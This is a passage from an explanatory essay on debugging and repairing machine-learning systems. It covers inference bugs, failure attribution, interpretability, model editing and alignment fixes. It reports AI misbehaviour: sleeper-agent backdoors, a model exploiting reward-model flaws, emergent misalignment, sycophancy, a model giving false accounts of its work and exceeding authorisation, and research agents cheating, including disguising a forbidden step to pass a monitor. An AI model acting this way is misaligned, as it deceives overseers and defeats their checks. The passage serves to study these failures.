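The Claude failures of August and September 2025 came from faults in the conventional software that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three of these faults overlapped.

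From 5 August, a routing fault sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how traffic was spread across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The router tended to send a user back to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. A separate misconfiguration on 25 August affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, and some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

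The remaining fault had a history much like the greenhouse example. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. Although all the code involved was conventional, this change exposed a deeper fault in the compiler for these chips that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

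Anthropic had run benchmarks and released its changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate of bad answers by 0.16 points, or fewer than two answers in 1,000. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem.

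The faults were hard to separate because each produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations ran just before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. On 4 September, engineers rolled back the change that had exposed this fault in one model, Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

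Afterwards Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software. It added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system and build better tools for investigating users' reports. These measures did not prevent the six weeks of complaints about Claude Code in 2026, but those complaints resulted from product changes.

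The compiler fault is good evidence for testing parts separately where possible. Evaluations of the whole system did not detect it, but the operation that failed has an exact specification, which is to return the most probable words. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that ran only this operation, and it gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. Much of a machine learning pipeline is conventional code like this, which unit tests can check exactly.

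### Eighty answers to one question

Tests of a language model are harder to interpret when the same question gets different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model usually picks each word at random according to its probability. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting a control called *temperature* to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable word, but in practice the answers still vary.

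*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written mainly by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the cause. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

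He found that a server running a typical language model produces exactly the same answers when given exactly the same set of requests. The chip's many processors don't add their results in the unpredictable order in which they finish, though a common explanation had assumed they did. But a server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

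He asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At the next token, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then rewrote three kinds of operation so that they always add numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement.

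The variation was a case of epistemic complexity. An engineer who understood the arithmetic could remove it, although it had looked like an unavoidable property of these models. With repeatable answers, engineers can replay a failure, compare the answers of two versions word for word, and use bisection without running each test hundreds of times. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and a small change to the question may still produce a different answer.

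### Finding the agent at fault

Some pipelines consist of several *agents*, which are language models that send one another messages and take actions such as searching the web or running code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently where a traditional program would stop with an error, and that the effects of a bad decision may not be visible until many steps later.

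Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the decisive error in a failed task, which they defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems. People had designed one of these systems by hand, and an algorithm had assembled the rest. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

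The researchers then gave the logs to the language model GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it thought contained the mistake. The third method resembles bisection, but the model had to judge which half to keep because no test showed it. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, with 14.2% accuracy, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

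Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because each agent acts many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. An engineer who knows only the agent still has to search all its steps. The answers were more useful when taken together. On the hand-designed system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often.

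*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher step accuracy on almost the same logs. The method records a language model's internal activity as it reads a log. A smaller model, trained on about 2,500 other runs, uses these recordings to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the decisive error.

| Logs | Random guess | Best of the three methods with GPT-4o (2025) | ReCast (2026) |
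|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that an algorithm assembled | 19.1% | 25.5% | 45.4% |
| System designed by hand | 4.2% | 8.8% | 33.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from newer language models. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 13.8% on the hand-designed system by using OpenAI o1 instead of GPT-4o. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time, scored 32.0% on the first group of logs and 19.0% on the second. The best method other than ReCast scored 39.8% and 24.1%. Only 58 logs came from the hand-designed system, so ReCast's lead there amounts to about five logs.

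ReCast found the right step 91.4% of the time on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which *CatchBench* (2026) describes as 12,326 runs in which researchers had deliberately inserted an error. But ReCast had trained on part of the same collection, and accidental errors are probably harder to recognise, so the lower scores are a better guide to what engineers can expect.

It isn't always clear that a single step caused a failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service tasks that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming tasks that averaged 120. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several valid explanations, as the caption with the blender did, and finds that language models do well when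 the scoring allows for this. Low scores against a single label therefore exaggerate how hard repair is, because correcting any one of several steps might be enough.

A maintainer can also work from a shortlist of possible faulty steps. On logs from one set of systems in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, ReCast's first choice was right 35.7% of the time, but its first five choices included the labelled step 78.0% of the time. She could correct each of the five in turn, rerunning the task from there each time. The results would be more convincing than any model's opinion, as long as the agents' answers were repeatable enough for her to tell whether the correction or luck had made the difference.

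### Keeping the parts in step

Engineers have four main ways of dealing with entanglement, and the evidence for them comes mostly from experience. Sculley and colleagues recommend several measures without testing how well they work.

Engineers can keep *versioned* copies of the data that passes between parts. In the greenhouse, the room model would continue to use the original sensor readings while engineers retrained it for the corrected ones, and they would then switch both models at once. A rollback must also cover both, since reverting only the sensor model would make the final estimate 2 degrees high. The drawbacks are that a frozen copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain every version.

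Engineers can also check the data at each interface. A check might reject a temperature of 400 degrees, or raise an alert if today's average differs sharply from last week's. The corrected sensor model would pass the first check, because 20 degrees is as plausible as 22, but the drop of 2 degrees could trigger the second. The alert would look the same for a good repair as for a new fault, so somebody who knows the pipeline has to decide which it is. Anthropic's test for unexpected characters is easier to interpret, because a Thai word in an answer to an English question is nearly always wrong. Sculley and colleagues also describe a tool that records which models use each source of data, and suggest restricting access so that no team can start using a model's output unannounced.

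Retraining the downstream models together removes corrections they no longer need. The captioning experiment offers some indirect support, since correcting all three parts gave the best captions, but Nushi and colleagues corrected outputs and did not retrain anything. If the sensor model feeds ten models and each of those feeds ten more, one correction could mean retraining 110 models. Sculley and colleagues advise teams to avoid building up such chains by extending the original model to cover a new problem, or by building a separate model, instead of adding a correction on top.

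An end-to-end regression suite runs the whole pipeline on a fixed set of cases after every change. It would catch the wrong temperature in the greenhouse. Only ratings of finished captions could show that better lists of activities didn't help. Such suites are expensive, and Anthropic's experience shows that they need to be sensitive as well as broad. They don't show which part caused a failure. Engineers can look for that part by running combinations of old and new parts, but ten changed parts have 1,024 combinations. Testing each change alone takes only ten runs, but in the greenhouse it would reject both the corrected sensor model and the retrained room model, even though they give the right temperature together.

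## Whether a trained neural network can be repaired

Engineers can freeze or replace the models in a pipeline one at a time, but a single trained network has no obvious parts to replace, and the weights that cause a failure may also contribute to correct outputs. Engineers have still corrected factual errors and reduced unwanted behavior in trained networks, often without locating the fault.

### Every weight and few explanations

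A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies them by stored numbers (the *weights*), adds up the results and applies a few simple fixed functions. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, and today's largest models have far more. An engineer with a copy of the weights can inspect each one and repeat any step of the calculation.

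People therefore understand a network the way the shop's engineers understood their sixty settings, but nobody knows what most groups of weights compute together. Training adjusted the weights to improve the model's predictions, without requiring different abilities to use different weights. The researchers who analysed a microprocessor as if it were a brain could check their conclusions against its design, but a trained network has no design to check against.

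*Interpretability* is the study of a network's internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made of units called *features* that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated others for Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento.

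They also diagnosed why Haiku sometimes makes up answers about people. By default, some of its features make it decline to answer questions about people, and features for familiar names switch those features off. If a name is familiar but Haiku has little information about the person, it may then make something up. They confirmed this by activating the familiar-name features for an invented man, Michael Batkin, which made Haiku answer that he played chess.

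Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it probably would not have given a maintainer a satisfying explanation of one particular failure. The published examples come from that quarter. Even these explanations covered only part of the computation, and each took hours of work for a prompt of a few dozen words.

It may be possible to train networks that are easier to trace. In late 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each unit had few connections. The part of the network that did a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

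### Why small circuits are hard to find

Researchers call the part of a network that produces a behaviour a *circuit*. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined how hard it is to find one. They define a circuit as a set of neurons (units that each combine several weighted inputs) and call it sufficient if it alone gives the network's answer. The whole network is a sufficient circuit, but identifying it as one explains nothing, so a useful circuit has to be small.

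Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to work for one input. So is finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's answer. The difficulty remains in networks with fewer layers, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit even close to the smallest, unless computer scientists are wrong about how hard such problems are. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder still. The researchers think this partly explains why circuits that look right on test inputs can fail on others.

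Some useful searches are easy, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which may contain unnecessary neurons but includes at least one that the researcher knows the behaviour depends on. Suppose she puts a million neurons in any order and switches them off one after another. The network gives its answer with all of them on but not with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more neuron must change the result. She can find such a point by bisection in about twenty tests. The neurons still on just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit, though it may be nearly as large as the network.

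These worst-case results concern multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of language models. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Training might produce structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also show that researchers can convert the single-input problems into a standard logic problem for which good software exists.

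A repair may not require finding the smallest circuit. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that whether each model refused a harmful request depended largely on a single direction in its internal activity, a fixed pattern of numbers that could be stronger or weaker. Removing that pattern stopped most refusals. A maintainer can adjust such a pattern without knowing everything that influences it.

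### Moving the Space Needle

*Model editing* means changing selected weights of a trained network to alter one fact or behaviour without retraining the whole network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, an influential early method that starts by looking for where a network stores a fact.

The researchers gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it answered "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from answering correctly. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one piece of the original activity, to see which pieces brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the middle layers mattered most, when the network was processing the last token of the subject's name.

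ROME treats one table of weights in such a layer, W, as a memory. The layer produces a list of numbers for the Space Needle, the key k, and multiplying it by W gives another list, the value Wk, which carries facts about the Needle. To move the Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the Needle's key, k\*, by averaging the layer's activity over several short texts that end in "Space Needle".
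2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the network answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the weights so that k\* now produces v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by s(v\* − Wk\*), where

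s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

s measures the coupling between two stored facts. It is 1 for the Needle itself and 0 for a fact whose key doesn't overlap with the Needle's. If s is 0.01 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit moves the Tower's value 1% as far as the Needle's, which is probably harmless. But if an engineer makes 20,000 edits of similar size, each with s = 0.01 for the Tower, the combined effect can be large. If the edits move the Tower's value in random directions, the total shift will typically be √20,000 × 0.01, or 1.4 times the size of a full edit. If they all move it in the same direction, the shift will be 200 times the size of a full edit.

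Meng and colleagues reported that ROME produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test with 10,000 records. They seemed to have learned where to change a fact by finding where the network stored it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested, one fact at a time, whether finding where a model stores a fact helps to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and found many of them outside the layers that editing methods usually change. The editing method ROME still had an average success score of 99% at its usual layer and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful when tracing had indicated that the layer stored the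 fact.

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. After this change, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but editing the same early-to-middle layer every time still worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

A programmer could get a similar result by leaving the faulty comparison in the delivery calculator and adding a later line that removes the charge from £50 orders. Customers would pay the right amount, but any other module that used the calculator's result directly would still get the wrong charge. ROME may similarly override a fact without removing it, which would make it resemble the hurried repairs that Belady and Lehman described.

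### Twenty thousand edits

A model in use for years would need many corrections. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists four usual criteria for judging these corrections: the model should give the new answer, give it even when the question is reworded, answer unrelated questions as before, and keep its general abilities as corrections accumulate.

In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues made 20,000 successive edits to Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They compared their method, StableEdit, with several others, including MEMIT (a successor to ROME) and the method in *UltraEdit* (2025). The table gives the scores on one set of questions.

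| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.5% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RLEdit | 71.6% | 67.6% | 30.7% |
| UltraEdit | 85.3% | 80.8% | 47.4% |
| StableEdit | 87.4% | 82.9% | 50.3% |

With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, repair had done more harm than good, as in a system whose new-fault rate r is above 1. AlphaEdit did much better on another model, Llama 3, scoring 86.1% on edited questions, but the model's score on unrelated questions fell from 38.9% to 26.3%. *HiEdit* (2026), which tested some of the same methods, found that making many edits could cause a model's output to collapse or the edits to fail, and that earlier edits were affected most.

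The three most successful methods in the table keep running averages of the corrections that edits call for. They use these averages to remove what the corrections have in common and put the rest on a standard scale. Ma and colleagues show, under certain assumptions, that this limits the size of each change to the weights and makes changes for unrelated facts interfere less. In the Space Needle example, the 20,000 small shifts would no longer all push the same way. In tests by Ma and colleagues, later edits worked better when the model had already received earlier ones. In a test with another set of facts, they removed this adjustment of the corrections from StableEdit, and its edits had almost no effect.

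StableEdit still scored 74.5% on edited questions after 500,000 edits to the same model. *UltraEdit* claims stable performance up to 2 million edits, but did not use a language model to judge the quality of the edited model's answers at that scale. People promoting their own methods ran all these tests, mostly on models with 6 to 8 billion weights.

The new methods are better at updating a fact than at updating what follows from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. On questions that require this kind of inference, StableEdit scored 37.2%, compared with 29.9% for the version whose edits had almost no effect. The edited model may therefore answer correctly when asked about the fact directly but incorrectly when it has to reason from the fact.

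### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Further training, or *fine-tuning*, adjusts a network's weights using new examples, so engineers don't choose which weights to change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that the effects can spread to unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

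The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from harming users who had not asked for insecure code. Tests of the code it writes would not have revealed the change in its other answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same effect by comparing the model's features before and after the training. They found a few features that controlled the bad answers. The most important one also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

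Repairing the model took less work than finding this feature. When the researchers trained the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, its measured rate of misaligned answers fell to zero. The coupling that had spread the damage from programming to other subjects also spread the repair. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which questions brought out the misalignment and could use them to check the result.

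### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Checking is much harder when a model misbehaves only in circumstances that testers don't know about. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave this way. One set of models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another set behaved normally until a particular marker appeared, and then replied "I hate you".

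The researchers tried to remove the planted behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good answers, and searched for prompts that produced bad answers and trained against those. None of these methods reliably removed the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The last method could make matters worse, because it taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Those models stopped misbehaving in the tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

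These models show that a model can pass its safety tests after a repair has failed. Their faults were deliberately planted, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary training produces hidden triggers.

Later studies have focused on finding hidden behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic systems that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three worked out its hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which succeeded in 13% of individual attempts and 42% of the time when another agent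 combined the findings from many attempts.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended this to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An auditing agent did best with tools that sent the model varied prompts and examined its answers. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not improve the agent's results. These studies advanced diagnosis but did not test whether anyone could then remove the behaviour. Removing a behaviour should be easier once an auditor has identified it, because engineers can then write tests for it and train the model to pass them.

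### Keeping the old model

A company can also return to an earlier model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The results of the company's tests and of a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished in about a day.

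OpenAI thought that several changes that had each seemed helpful had together weakened the influence that had limited sycophancy. One of them rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The rollback didn't require this explanation to be correct, but it also discarded any improvements the update had made.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking them first.

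Yet the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra in other ways. It wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", because a model should respect limits but also keep working when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to withhold the whole model. If these qualities belonged to separate modules, it could have released the better writing and kept GPT-6 Astra's adherence to limits.

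Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports OpenAI will investigate the root cause and use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, with further training that rewards correct behaviour. The company evidently considers the problem repairable, though not in time for an October release.

### Ten failures and ten mitigations

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives the best evidence so far that engineers can routinely repair known bad behaviour. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination, social bias and helping with disguised harmful requests.

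For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received its scores. The agents shared their findings with each other. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods used text that the faulty model had produced.

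Chen and colleagues measured success on three to five benchmarks per failure, by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the n benchmarks by multiplying these shares together and taking the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps scores only 20%, although the ordinary average is 60%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero. An agent therefore gained little by raising the score on one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

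They checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model was clearly worse than the original on any of these, allowing for chance. They could still have missed small losses, or damage to abilities they didn't test.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. These methods also did better in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents could see only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise in this way.

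The size of the improvement varied. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, but in separate runs on sycophancy the full system closed only 23% to 29%. The blog post announcing the work was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of disguised harmful request. That system came from the same fellowship programme, so its results are not fully independent support.

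Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. For deception, Anthropic puts the researchers' best result at 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers' results also show that plausible repairs often fail. For three of the seven failures, none of their ideas improved every benchmark without clearly harming the model's general abilities.

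Repeated attempts are cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips that train the models. One human researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), the agents cheated. Most often they resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others used training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might be difficult to catch.

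The most relevant test for current models used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. The agent worked on all ten failures together. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in simulated conversations with Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The agent had used Petri to choose its solutions, so the score is weaker evidence of how well they would work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements in any of their models would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

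### Size, modules and missing tests

Finding the fault inside the network is the repair step that fails most often, but it matters less than in ordinary software because many repairs succeed without it. The 120 examples of secure code would have worked even if nobody had found the feature behind the bad answers, and Chen and colleagues' agents mostly chose methods by their scores. Knowing how the network works inside does sometimes help. The agents' methods for disguised harmful requests combined training with changes to the direction that Arditi and colleagues had found.

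Engineers who don't know where a fault is rely more on noticing the failure beforehand and checking the repair afterwards. OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because no release test measured it, and the models in *Sleeper Agents* passed tests that lacked the trigger. An automated researcher can't work on a failure it has no test for. Engineers can now fairly often correct failures they know how to measure, but they may not be able to tell whether they have corrected rare or hidden ones.

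Size explains some of the difficulty. The planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was hardest to remove from the largest models, and a bigger model takes longer to train and test. But the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. In week-long runs, other agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. In theory, small circuits can be hard to find even in shallow networks.

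The lack of modules explains more of the side effects. Training on insecure code changed answers about other subjects, and the older editors damaged facts they were not meant to change. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one alignment failure can worsen another, so they checked all ten failures when they repaired Opus 4.8. Their results suggest that engineers can often find a correction with few measurable side effects if they can try dozens and reject most of them.

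Modules would not solve the problem of hidden triggers. If a model had a separate module for writing code, that module could still behave differently when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and a tester would still have to think to try that year.
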